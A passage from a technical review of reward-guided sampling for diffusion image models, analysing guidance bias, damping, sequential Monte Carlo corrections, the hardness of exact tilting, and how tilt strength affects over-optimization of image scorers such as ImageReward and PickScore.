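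Exact guidance gives π whether or not the sampler adds noise, but when the guidance has an error, adding fresh noise during sampling makes the damage much smaller. In the same Gaussian case with the memoryless noise left in, one-sample guidance at s = 1 keeps 25% of the variance and moves the mean 86% of the way to a. The mean never passes a, and even under a very strong tilt the sampler keeps at least half the variance of π. The exponential collapse in the table thus comes from combining the plug-in estimate with a deterministic sampler. Takakura and colleagues deliberately use noisy sampling with guidance that, for an ordinary reward, equals one-sample guidance on average. They choose this guidance because it raises the expected reward fastest at each moment. They can estimate it without bias, but even an unbiased estimate of it doesn't lead to π.

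### Damping the early steps

In the Gaussian case, the exact guidance is the average one-sample guidance divided by 1 + 2βσ²_{1|t}, where σ²_{1|t} is the variance of the finished image given x_t. Early in sampling, x_t could still become many different images, and the exponential average in h_t already gives extra weight to those with high rewards. Moving x_t a little then changes log h_t less than the one-sample gradient suggests. Dandapanthula and Boffi correct the error by replacing β with a damped strength:

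β_t = β / (1 + 2βσ²_{1|t}), where σ²_{1|t} = v(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²v)

With β = 1 and v = 1, β_t is one third at the start, one half at the midpoint and 1 at the end. The correction needs no extra network evaluations and is exact when the base variance is the same in every direction. For other models, Dandapanthula and Boffi treat √v as a setting to tune. DAS's tempering also starts with a weak reward gradient and ends with the full one, which may be part of why it helped.

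Two-dimensional simulations support this. With v = 0.5 and β = 3, the case s = 1.5 in the table, the one-sample results clustered as tightly as predicted, using more predictions didn't help, and damping recovered the tilted distribution. Dandapanthula and Boffi also tried mixtures of two Gaussians with slanted shapes, unequal weights and off-centre positions. Damping restored a spread consistent with π in each of these, but it only partly corrected the problem when the reward had two separate peaks.

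The direction of the bias depends on the shape of the reward. Takakura and colleagues note that the one-sample estimate has no bias for a linear reward on a Gaussian, because σ²_{1|t} adds the same constant to log h_t everywhere. If the reward curves upward, as r(x) = +‖x − a‖² does, one-sample guidance is too weak. With s = 0.25, the exact tilt doubles the variance, while one-sample guidance raises it by only 65%. Plug-in guidance is therefore too strong for rewards that curve downward, as any smooth reward does near a peak.

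### Why more predictions help slowly

With k predictions, the sampler averages their reward gradients, weighting predictions with higher rewards more heavily. In the Gaussian case, this can change the one-sample guidance only through a weighted average of k draws from a standard normal distribution. That average can't exceed the largest draw, whose expected value is at most √(2 log k), or about 2.0 for k = 8 and 3.7 for k = 1,000.

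Dandapanthula and Boffi turn this into a bound on the finished samples. Samples made with k predictions can be paired with samples made with one so that the two in each pair are at most C√(log k) apart, where C doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Doubling the bound from its value at k = 8 would take 8⁴ = 4,096 predictions. The bound matters most far from the reward's maximum, because the error of one-sample guidance grows in proportion to the distance between the expected finished image and a, and correcting a large error takes exponentially many predictions. For images already close to a, the bound allows for a few predictions to help but doesn't guarantee that they will.

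### Missing the better mode

Real image models have many modes, and exact guidance can pull an image towards a distant one. In a mixture of Gaussians, every mode contributes to h_t, and a mode with a high enough reward can dominate even when it is far from the current x_t. With one-sample guidance, the predicted image usually lies in the mode that x_t is already heading for, so a better mode elsewhere has almost no effect on the gradient.

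The earlier example of two equally probable modes, whose rewards differ by R, shows the extreme case. The reward is flat within each mode, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and guidance with any finite number of predictions leaves the images split evenly between the modes. The exact tilt gives the better mode probability 1/(1 + exp(−βR)), and best-of-n selects it with probability 1 − 2^(−n). With β = 5 and R = 1, the exact tilt's probability is 99.3%. In a simulation with these values, one-sample guidance reached the better mode 50.2% of the time, best-of-4 93.1% and best-of-8 99.6%.

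Best-of-n overshoots the exact tilt whenever n is greater than log₂(1 + exp(βR)), which happens from n = 8 when βR = 5 and from n = 2 when βR = 1. Best-of-n therefore makes up for weak mode selection only if n matches the tilt, and nobody knows the matching n for an image model.

A flat reward is a hard test for any gradient-based method. When Dandapanthula and Boffi used a smooth, bump-shaped reward with the same two modes, one-sample guidance did produce more images in the better mode, and best-of-n increased that share further.

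Dandapanthula and Boffi's checkerboard experiment combines both problems. The base model samples evenly from 18 squares in the plane, and the reward is a smooth bump centred on one point, with β = 10. Rejection sampling easily gives exact samples from π. Their table compares 5,000 samples per method. Total variance is the sum of the two coordinates' variances, and the best-of-n rows use one-sample guidance.

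| Method | Mean reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Guidance, k = 1 | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Guidance, k = 8 | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Guidance alone falls well short of the exact tilt here, with too low a mean reward and samples spread over too many squares. Using eight predictions closes only about a quarter of the gap in reward. Best-of-4 without damping overshoots, with a higher reward than π and less than a quarter of its variance. Best-of-4 with damping comes closest to π overall, though plain best-of-2 is almost as close. Both matches depend on settings that can be checked only because π is known.

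### The FLUX.1 images

Dandapanthula and Boffi also guided FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, using three rewards. The first measures how bright a circle in the top right corner is relative to the rest of the picture, the second measures how blue the picture is, and the third is ImageReward.

With the brightness reward, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene to brighten the circle, while damped guidance kept the welder. With the blueness reward, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue but left the fox orange. With ImageReward, a prompt for a split scene of a miner above and below ground produced a single dramatic scene under ordinary guidance and a split scene under damped guidance. Dandapanthula and Boffi report that damped guidance matched or exceeded guidance that used eight predictions,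 while using an eighth of the compute per step.

These pictures are suggestive but mostly qualitative, with four images per setting. The damped runs used β = 100, while the ordinary runs used 50 or 100 depending on the prompt, and the amount of damping also varied. For numerical stability, the code rescales the guidance gradient to length one and applies it in only five of the 28 steps, so β sets the size of each guidance update and no longer corresponds to the tilt strength in π.

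The pictures also don't show that the sampler overshot π. A strong tilt towards blueness might wash out the fox even with exact sampling, because orange fur lowers the reward. Damping keeps the fox either by bringing the sampler closer to π or by weakening the optimization of a bad reward, and we can't tell which without samples from π.

One FLUX.1 experiment does include numerical results. The prompt describes a desert diner with a neon sign. The reward comes from asking Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text, whether the sign clearly shows the word "ECLIPSE". The table gives the average probability the model assigned to "yes" over 20 images per method.

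| Method | Single image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, k = 1 | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance, k = 8 | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the reward it was meant to increase here, from 0.781 to 0.626. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe this as reward hacking, but over-optimization in the usual sense requires the reward to rise. More likely, the gradient of this reward was a poor guide to legible lettering. Most of the improvement came from selection, and at best-of-16 the differences between the four methods are within the margins of error.

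### Why guidance can also under-optimize

Kim and colleagues found that guidance tends to under-optimize, which is compatible with the account in which guidance pulls too hard. Guidance can overshoot within a mode and still have too low an average reward because it leaves many images in poor modes, as on the checkerboard. The reward's curvature may add to the shortfall there, since a bump-shaped reward curves downward near its centre but upward further out.

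The noise schedule also introduces error. The memoryless schedule needs unlimited noise at the start, so practical samplers use less, which leaves the finished image dependent on the starting noise. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that, for a Gaussian, this dependence makes even exact guidance move the mean too little and leave too much variance. Let ψ be the squared correlation between the starting noise and the finished value. At s = 1 and ψ = 0.5, the mean covers 50% of the distance to a instead of 67%, and 38% of the variance remains instead of 33%. This error partly offsets the plug-in error, but exact guidance cannot recover π under any schedule with ψ above zero.

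The experiments also used different guidance strengths. Kim and colleagues left two of their methods at the default strengths, whereas Dandapanthula and Boffi chose large values to study overshooting. The low target scores Kim and colleagues observed are compatible with too much concentration within each mode.

### What the weights in SMC correct

The Gaussian formulas describe guidance alone, but SMC methods such as DAS use weights to correct their guided proposals, so errors in the intermediate estimates don't change the target. The output is still generally biased when the number of particles is finite, as *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) points out.

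This bias pulls the output toward the proposal's distribution. With a single particle, the weights have no effect, so DAS reduces to ordinary guidance with fresh noise. As the number of particles grows, the output distribution moves from the proposal's to π. A run with few particles will therefore tend to overshoot if its proposals do, and to fall short if they come from the base model. Without tempering, DAS applies the full reward gradient from the first step, when guidance should be weakest according to the Gaussian analysis, so its over-optimization is consistent with this explanation.

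Reweighting only redistributes probability among images that the proposal produced, so it can't recover a mode if guidance has put all the particles in another. Too much concentration within a mode is also hard to undo. At s = 1, π has more than twice the variance of deterministic one-sample guidance. Weighting the guided samples by the ratio of π's density to their own would give weights with infinite variance, because the rare samples far from the centre would get very large weights. DAS keeps the base model's noise in its proposals, which widens them and should make the correction easier.

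*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) bounds the bias of SMC by a quantity proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of particles. The bound is zero when the weights never vary, and with a good enough proposal a single particle can be enough. Improving the guidance, for example by damping it, can therefore reduce the number of particles needed without changing the target.

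Resampling more often can make the bias worse. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on random motion along a line, in which SMC resamples after each of n steps. Its error, measured as the largest difference between its probability and the target's for any event, is proportional to n/N for n between 2 and N. This happens even though the reward is smooth and the intermediate value estimates are nearly consistent from one step to the next. Two distortions add up over the steps. Particles copied from the same ancestor share its random errors, and every round of resampling adds new ones. The algorithm also divides each weight by the total for the group, so a good particle counts for less in a group that happens to have done well.

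The theorem doesn't apply directly to DAS, which typically has more steps than particles, resamples only when the weights become unequal, and uses a less noisy resampling scheme. But it does imply that adding steps can require adding particles. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by generating complete guided images independently and accepting or rejecting each one according to its weight. Under their regularity conditions, the error falls faster than any inverse power of the number of accept-or-reject rounds, and adding steps doesn't slow this decrease.

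According to *VASR* (2026), a poorly designed resampling scheme also destroys the diversity of the particles. *VASR* uses systematic resampling, a low-variance scheme that applies the same random shift to all the particles.

No resampling scheme can rule out the batch of identical copies that Uehara and colleagues warn of at very low temperatures. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) proves that, for a fixed set of candidates with a single highest-scoring candidate, the probability of this outcome approaches 1 as the tilt gets stronger. Suppose one of 16 images has an aesthetic score 0.05 higher than the other 15, which are tied. At β = 100, it gets 91% of the weight, and a low-variance scheme makes 14 or 15 copies of it. The score difference has the same effect on relative weights under π, but π spreads its weight over all the images the base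 model can make, not just these 16. The copies can still diverge if resampling happens early enough for the remaining noise to separate them.

### How hard is exact tilting?

There is a limit to how far better algorithms can reduce these errors. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) prove in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* that no efficient algorithm can sample from the tilted target for every base model, even approximately and even when the reward is a simple quadratic penalty. The proof assumes that some problems in the class NP have no efficient randomized algorithm, as most complexity theorists believe.

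The proof turns a sampler into a solver for PARTITION, a classic hard problem. Given a list of d whole numbers, such as 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, PARTITION asks whether one can split it into two groups with equal sums. The base model draws each of d coordinates as +1 or −1 with equal probability, so a sample assigns every number w_i to one of two groups. The reward is

r(x) = −(d + 5) · (w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)²

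An equal split has reward 0 and therefore weight 1. In any other split, the two sums differ by at least 1, so its weight is at most exp(−(d + 5)). There are 2^d possible splits, so the unequal ones have a total weight below 1/200. If an equal split exists, a sample from the tilted target will be an equal split with probability above 99%. An efficient sampler would therefore solve PARTITION efficiently.

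The base model in this proof is trivial to sample from, and the reward depends on only one weighted sum. When the base is a single Gaussian, tilting it by a reward of the same type gives a distribution with a simple closed form. The problem is hard here because the sampler has to search 2^d separate modes for a few good ones. DAS's convergence guarantee doesn't conflict with this result, because the number of particles it needs could grow exponentially.

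This is a worst-case result. PARTITION is hard only when the numbers are extremely large, which here means an extremely strong tilt. Moitra and colleagues say their theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the reward's coefficients, though they think one is unlikely. Nobody has shown that tilting FLUX.1 towards PickScore involves a problem of this kind.

Some rewards do allow efficient sampling. For a linear reward, the exact gradient for the tilted model is the base model's gradient at a shifted input, plus a constant, so a sampler can use the pretrained network without estimating future rewards. Moitra and colleagues use this as a building block for quadratic rewards that curve upward in a few directions. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), by the same team, extends it to any convex reward that depends on only a few directions.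 The algorithm covers the reward from above with tangent planes, samples from the linear tilts they define, and rejects some samples to correct for the difference. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of directions. These guarantees don't cover learned image scorers, which are neither convex nor limited to a few known directions.

Changing the penalty for leaving the base model can also make sampling easier. A KL penalty reweights the base model's samples, while a Wasserstein penalty penalizes how far each sample moves. Moitra and colleagues show that for concave rewards, including the one in the PARTITION proof, one can sample from the Wasserstein version by drawing a base sample and moving it to the nearby point with the best trade-off between reward and distance. In their example, the base distribution has two equal peaks at −2 and 2, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². With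 their settings, the KL tilt leaves about 11% of the probability in the left peak and shifts its centre to about −1.5. The Wasserstein version moves the whole left peak to 0, midway between the original peaks, where the base model rarely puts anything. For images, a Wasserstein target would be easier to sample from under these rewards, but it would protect much less against pictures that the base model would hardly ever make.

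## How does the strength of the tilt change what gets exploited?

Raising the tilt strength β generally raises the target reward and makes the images more alike. Whether the images also get worse depends on the scorer and on how the sampler reaches high scores. Samplers that only choose among images have exploited ImageReward very little, while one that follows its gradient produced images that scored higher but matched the prompt less well. The nominal β is also a poor guide to how strongly a sampler optimizes the reward.

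### What each scorer gets wrong

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, measured the scorers' biases by optimizing one scorer and checking the others. They gave FLUX.1-dev 200 varied prompts and kept the highest-scoring image for each. Their budget of 2,880 network evaluations allowed 96 images per prompt. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that takes images and text, as a separate judge to grade each picture from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality.

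| Scorer used to choose | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three combined | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by aesthetic score slightly lowered CLIPScore, and vice versa, but Gemini's grade still rose. The damage was clearer on T2I-CompBench, a set of prompts that tests whether an image has the requested colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. Picking the image with the highest aesthetic score out of about 64 cut the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583. The scores for colour, shape, number and complex scenes also fell slightly, and only the position score rose. Picking by ImageReward improved all six scores.

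Ma and colleagues suspect that the aesthetic predictor favours highly stylized pictures that stray from the prompt, and that CLIPScore favours a literal match to the prompt over good looks. Their results show the trade-off, but not which styles or colours are behind it.

ImageReward did well in this test, but it can be exploited too. In *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of DAS, used several methods to steer Stable Diffusion v1.5 towards ImageReward, making four images per prompt. They held out two measures for evaluation: CLIPScore and GenEval, a benchmark that uses detectors to check for the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions.

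| Method | ImageReward (target) | CLIPScore | GenEval | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.00 | 0.271 | 0.426 | 0.313 |
| Universal Guidance | 0.27 | 0.261 | 0.364 | 0.461 |
| SMC without gradients | 0.64 | 0.283 | 0.517 | 0.155 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.51 | 0.280 | 0.511 | 0.224 |

Universal Guidance follows the reward's gradient. It over-optimized ImageReward, raising that score while both held-out measures fell. SMC raised ImageReward more than twice as far and improved both held-out measures. ImageReward evidently gives high scores to some pictures with the wrong content, but these seem to be rare among the base model's own images, which are all that SMC selects from. A diversity measure would not have revealed the problem, since Universal Guidance produced the most varied images in the table. Using gradients isn't always harmful, since DATE uses them to adjust the representation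 of the prompt and improved ImageReward and both held-out measures.

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, found a similar contrast on the same base model. Gradient guidance raised ImageReward from 0.19 to 0.67 but left HPSv2 at 0.245. Selecting among four particles raised ImageReward to 0.90 and HPSv2 to 0.263.

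When Kim and colleagues steered towards HPSv2 with Best-of-N Guidance, mean ImageReward rose from −0.02 to 0.32 and GenEval from 0.427 to 0.487, so HPSv2 showed no obvious weakness at that strength. Steering towards its successor, HPSv3, with the same method lowered ImageReward from 0.440 to 0.399, but the HPSv3 score itself barely rose, so this result is little evidence of what a strong tilt would exploit. The DAS experiments had already shown large gains in PickScore while held-out rewards also rose.

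Much of the evidence about colour and detail comes from selected examples. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows image sequences from Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which adjusts the sampler's random noise until the score rises. With the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards, the images drift towards oversaturated colours and lose detail. In another example, the prompt is for a fly, but the final image contains no fly despite its high aesthetic score. These examples show that the scorers can reward such faults, but not how often a tilted sampler would produce them. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), which studies a different type of image model, also describes the aesthetic predictor as prone to ignoring prompt details. It reports the least hacking on compositional prompts with ImageReward and with LLaVA-OneVision,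 a larger model that takes images and text.

### Varying β in Feynman-Kac steering

Feynman-Kac steering, the selection method of Singhal and colleagues, is a form of SMC that can use the base model's denoising steps as proposals. The reward then enters only through resampling, so its gradient isn't needed. The weights can take several forms, as long as their product over a run equals exp(βr(x₀)). The "difference" form is the usual SMC weight, which depends on the change in a particle's predicted reward. The "max" form uses exp(β × the highest predicted reward so far) at each intermediate resampling and divides out the excess at the end.

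The max and difference forms have the same target, but they can behave very differently with four particles. If a particle's predicted reward stays constant over four intermediate resamplings, the selection pressure under the max form adds up to 4β before the final correction, which cannot bring back discarded particles. In the experiments, the max form gave better GenEval scores than the difference form but could leave less variety.

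An appendix varies β with ImageReward as the target and HPSv2 held out. All runs used four particles, so the search effort didn't change. The table shows averages over all particles in runs that resampled at evenly spaced steps. Diversity is the average squared distance between particles in CLIP's representation space.

| Base model | β | ImageReward (target) | HPSv2 (held out) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
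| SD v1.4 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.245 | 0.348 |
| SD v1.4 | 1 | 0.502 | 0.252 | 0.173 |
| SD v1.4 | 10 | 0.811 | 0.258 | 0.091 |
| SD v2.1 | 0 | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.318 |
| SD v2.1 | 1 | 0.579 | 0.257 | 0.164 |
| SD v2.1 | 10 | 0.891 | 0.264 | 0.087 |
| SDXL | 0 | 0.871 | 0.289 | 0.248 |
| SDXL | 10 | 1.211 | 0.296 | 0.071 |

HPSv2, the held-out reward, rose with ImageReward throughout, and it gained roughly as much per point of ImageReward from β = 1 to β = 10 as from β = 0 to β = 1. It therefore still covaried positively with the target at the strongest setting. Variety fell by more than 70% in all three models, though with only four particles, much of that loss may come from copying rather than from a narrower π.

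β may not have been the only thing that changed. The appendix describes difference weights, but its best ImageReward scores at β = 10 are identical to those in the main experiments, which used max weights.

The effect of a stronger tilt also depended on when resampling took place. Singhal and colleagues compared β = 2 with β = 10 on GenEval. With evenly spaced resampling, the stronger tilt gave a better score on all four models, for example 0.526 instead of 0.491 on SD v1.4. When most of the resampling took place between steps 10 and 30 of 100, the stronger tilt lowered the score on SD v1.4 and v2.1, made no difference on v1.5 and raised it only on SDXL. At that early stage, a high β partly amplifies errors in the predicted reward. The stronger tilt reduced diversity in every case.

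### Putting β on a common scale

The strength of the tilt depends on both β and the scale of the scorer's output, so β can't be interpreted without knowing that scale. Dividing the output by 100 and multiplying β by 100 leaves π unchanged. The DAS experiments, for example, used PickScore at about a hundredth of its raw scale.

One can remove the units by dividing by the reward's standard deviation. For a given prompt, let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the base model's images, and let z(x) = (r(x) − m)/s. Then

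exp(βr(x)) = exp(βm) · exp(βs · z(x))

The first factor is the same for every image and cancels when the distribution is normalized. What remains is a tilt by the standardized reward z with strength

b = βs

If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the tilt raises their mean by b standard deviations, and the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the base model is b²/2. To use the same b with two scorers, one generates images for the prompt from the base model, measures the standard deviation s of each scorer's rewards, and sets β = b/s for each scorer. The images should all come from the same prompt, because a standard deviation pooled across prompts also includes differences between easy and hard prompts, which the tilt cannot change.

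The published best-of-n gains allow rough estimates of s. The best of four draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 96 about 2.5. Dividing the gains by these numbers gives the following values.

| Base model | Scorer | Estimated s | b at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | ImageReward | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| SD v2.1 | ImageReward | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| SDXL | ImageReward | 0.35 | 3.5 |
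| FLUX.1-dev | ImageReward | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Aesthetic predictor | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIPScore | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The Stable Diffusion rows use data from Singhal and colleagues, and the FLUX rows use data from Ma and colleagues, who used different prompts. On FLUX, the same β tilts about six times as strongly towards the aesthetic predictor as towards CLIPScore. Even with a single scorer, β = 10 is a much stronger tilt on SD v1.4 than on SDXL, because SDXL's images vary less in reward.

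At β = 1, the bell-curve formula predicts a mean ImageReward of about 0.54 for SD v1.4 and 0.62 for SD v2.1. The Feynman-Kac results with four particles were fairly close, at 0.50 and 0.58. At β = 10, the formula predicts 3.3 for SD v1.4, which is above ImageReward's upper limit of about 2. A bell curve can't describe the rewards that far out, but the true mean under π should still be very high. The measured mean was 0.81, only about one standard deviation above the base model, and the gains on the other two models were also close to one standard deviation.

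A shift of one standard deviation is roughly the gain from picking the best of four ordinary images, and four particles probably couldn't go much further, whatever the value of β. The rising HPSv2 scores therefore show that a shift of this size was harmless, but not that sampling from π at β = 10 would be.

Rescaling also doesn't account for exploits in the tail. In the earlier example with three kinds of image, s is 0.31, and the exploits score more than nine standard deviations above the mean. Quality starts to fall at b = 0.33. A scorer with the same standard deviation but no exploits could be used with a much stronger tilt before quality fell.

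### Best-of-N Guidance and a different meaning of β

Best-of-N Guidance, the method of Kim and colleagues, also carries several particles but never copies or deletes them. At certain steps it predicts a clean image from each particle, scores the predictions and finds the best. It then pulls every other particle towards it, by adding

(best predicted image − the particle's own predicted image) / σ_t²

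to the gradient that guides denoising, where σ_t² is the noise variance. A softer version replaces the best prediction with a weighted average of all of them. For particle i, prediction j gets a weight proportional to

p(x_t^i | x̂₀^j) · exp(βr(x̂₀^j))

where p is the probability density of particle i if prediction j were the true clean image. As β grows without limit, the best prediction gets all the weight.

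Kim and colleagues varied β in the soft version on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with ImageReward as the reward. They used four particles and guided the same steps each time.

| β | Mean ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.001 | 0.313 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.313 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.311 |
| 1,000 | 0.131 | 0.300 |
| 5,000 | 0.564 | 0.234 |
| 10,000 | 0.595 | 0.214 |

β = 100 does nothing here, although Feynman-Kac steering has a large effect with the same scorer at β = 10. The likely reason is the density p. A Stable Diffusion image in compressed form has 16,384 numbers, so a particle usually fits its own prediction far better than another particle's, and the log densities may differ by hundreds. The reward term has to outweigh that difference before it can affect the average. This β is therefore not the tilt strength of π, and Kim and colleagues say that the soft version does not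 target π exactly. The reward–diversity trade-off is similar to that of the Feynman-Kac sweep, but the two scales have no common unit, even after dividing by s.

This sweep has no held-out reward. A separate test multiplied the guidance term by a scale from 1 to 10. With Universal Guidance, ImageReward rose and CLIPScore fell as the scale went from 1 to 7.5. Best-of-N Guidance had a much better trade-off, but at a scale of 10 its CLIPScore also dropped and the images became oversaturated. Both measures depend on the guidance scale, so this decline doesn't prove that π contains oversaturated images.

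Guiding more steps also strengthens the optimization, but it adds calls to the scorer. At a guidance scale of 1, increasing the guided steps from 4 to 35 raised mean ImageReward from 0.02 to 0.71 and cut diversity from 0.319 to 0.121.

Which steps the method guides may affect what kind of improvement the reward brings. Kim and colleagues applied four guided steps at different points in a 100-step run and kept the best of four images:

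| Guided steps | ImageReward (target) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 0.532 |
| 20 to 24 | 0.753 | 0.523 |
| 40 to 44 | 0.875 | 0.559 |
| 60 to 64 | 0.849 | 0.526 |
| 80 to 84 | 0.866 | 0.528 |

Guidance near the end of sampling raised ImageReward almost as much as guidance in the middle, but it didn't improve GenEval. The objects and their positions are mostly settled by that point, so the extra reward has to come from finer changes. The GenEval differences are small, though, and chance alone could move a score by about 0.02 in a single run on 553 prompts.

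### More search at the same strength

If a sampler draws exactly from π, extra samples don't change the average reward. But many methods return only the highest-scoring particle, whose reward grows with the number of particles. For normally distributed rewards, the mean under π is b standard deviations above the base model's, and the best of N independent draws from π averages about 1 standard deviation above that for N = 4 and 3.4 for N = 2,000. Adding particles therefore optimizes the reward harder even when β stays the same.

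The experiments of Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, illustrate this. Their method stores partly denoised images as the nodes of a tree, so that later runs can learn from earlier ones. Each round starts from noise and follows existing branches, choosing those with high estimated values more often. It then adds a new branch, finishes the image and scores it. Finally, it updates the value of every node along the path by

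v = (1/β) log(average of exp(βv) over the node's branches)

The values come from finished images instead of blurry predictions, and the samples converge to π as the number of rounds grows. A variant, DTS*, searches for a single good image by always following the most promising branch, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried.

Jain and colleagues first tested sampling on a problem where the target is approximately known. The base model generates small images like those in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The reward is the log-probability that a classifier assigns to the requested class, and β is 1, so π is the base model's distribution over images of that class, which can be compared with real images of the class. The comparison uses FID, a distance between two sets of images, so lower is better. Each method could use up to a million network evaluations.

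| Method | Mean reward | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | −0.002 | 0.486 | 0.551 |
| TDS (SMC with gradients) | −0.046 | 0.487 | 0.469 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | −0.102 | 0.313 | 0.487 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | −0.305 | 0.195 | 0.542 |
| DAS | −0.584 | 0.241 | 0.530 |

The two methods with the highest rewards were the furthest from the real images. TDS is essentially DAS without tempering, so its result supports the view that the untempered sampler overshoots π. DAS had the lowest reward but the second-best FID, which is consistent with tempering leaving it somewhat short of π. The real images only approximate the target, because the classifier was only about 85% accurate and the base model is imperfect.

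Jain and colleagues tested text-to-image generation with Stable Diffusion v1.5, the aesthetic predictor and 45 animal prompts. They increased the compute and recorded the highest score each method found. Feynman-Kac steering scored highest at every amount of compute, but they describe its images as severely over-optimized on all prompts. DTS* scored lower and kept the animals recognizable. They based these judgements on looking at the images, without a held-out reward.

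The displayed images used 100,000 network evaluations per prompt, enough for about 2,000 particles at 50 steps per image. If the aesthetic score varies about as much here as on FLUX, tilting with β = 10 would raise the mean by 2.4 standard deviations, and picking the best of 2,000 independent draws from π would add another 3.4. The tilt alone therefore can't explain the over-optimization.

The comparison may also have used two different tilt strengths. Feynman-Kac steering ran at β = 10 with max weights, whereas the default in Jain and colleagues' paper is β = 1. They suggest that DTS* resists over-optimization because its values average over many possible images, so a rare spike in the reward has little effect. The size of that effect depends heavily on β. An exploit with probability 0.001 and a reward 3 points above the rest adds only 2% to the average of exp(βr) at β = 1. At β = 10, it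 contributes ten billion times as much as all the other images combined.

Ma and colleagues call a scorer a "verifier" and the effect of too much search "verifier hacking". They first saw it on ImageNet, where choosing images by a classifier's confidence made the classes more recognizable but reduced variety. They argue that choosing the best of many unrelated images quickly leads to images the scorer overrates, because nothing limits the search. They therefore tried two local methods. One looks for better starting noise near the current best, and the other adds noise to a half-finished image and tries several ways of completing it.

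On FLUX, the local methods restrained the search but brought little visible benefit. With the aesthetic predictor as the scorer, unrestricted search reached an aesthetic score of 6.38 and a CLIPScore of 0.69, while the local methods reached aesthetic scores of 6.33 and 6.31 and CLIPScores of 0.69 and 0.70. Gemini graded unrestricted search higher with every scorer. At this budget, the local methods mostly seem to have optimized less.

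### Restraints other than a higher temperature

DNO needs a restraint most, because its basic form has nothing that corresponds to a temperature. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) treat the finished image as a function M(z) of all the random noise z used in sampling. They start from ordinary noise and repeatedly move z along the gradient of r(M(z)). They prove that, if the reward is smooth enough and the steps are small enough, each step raises the expected reward until the gradient vanishes. The number of steps therefore sets the strength of the optimization, and there is no fixed target like π to stop at.

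Tang and colleagues found that the optimized images sometimes had high rewards but were unlike anything the base model would normally produce, so they added a penalty for improbable noise. Some statistics of long random vectors are very predictable. For example, the squares of 16,384 standard normal numbers add up to about 16,384, with a standard deviation of only 181. If optimization pushes such a statistic far outside its usual range, the network receives noise of a kind it almost never saw in training. The penalty doesn't change the reward, so it still allows an attractive picture without the requested fly if ordinary-looking noise can produce it.

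Zhai and colleagues argue that restraints on noise are insufficient. They prove that two noise vectors can be close together and still lead to very different image distributions. MIRA therefore penalizes changes in the images:

loss = −r(x₀) + ρ · KL(images from z ‖ images from z₀)

where z₀ is the original noise and ρ sets the size of the penalty. This KL divergence is too hard to compute, so MIRA replaces it with

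Σ_t σ_t² ( ‖s(x_t | z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z)‖² )

averaged over sampling runs. Here s is the network's estimate of the gradient of the log-density, and σ_t² comes from the noise schedule.

The proof is a good objection to restraints based on distance from z₀, but it doesn't rule out all restraints on noise. If the distribution of optimized noise over many runs is close in KL divergence to that of ordinary noise, the distribution of images must be at least as close to the base model's. This is because the sampler turns noise into images by a fixed rule, which can't increase KL divergence. Keeping the noise distribution close is difficult in practice because DNO optimizes one noise vector at a time, and a penalty on a single vector can constrain only some of its statistics.

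MIRA's own penalty isn't a strict limit on the KL divergence either, so it is safer to treat it as a heuristic that keeps the new denoising path similar to the original one. The formula becomes negative whenever the new path has larger gradients than the original, which a KL divergence cannot be. In the experiments, MIRA also optimized the noise at every step, as DNO does. The noise then determines the image completely, and the KL divergence between two different fixed images is infinite.

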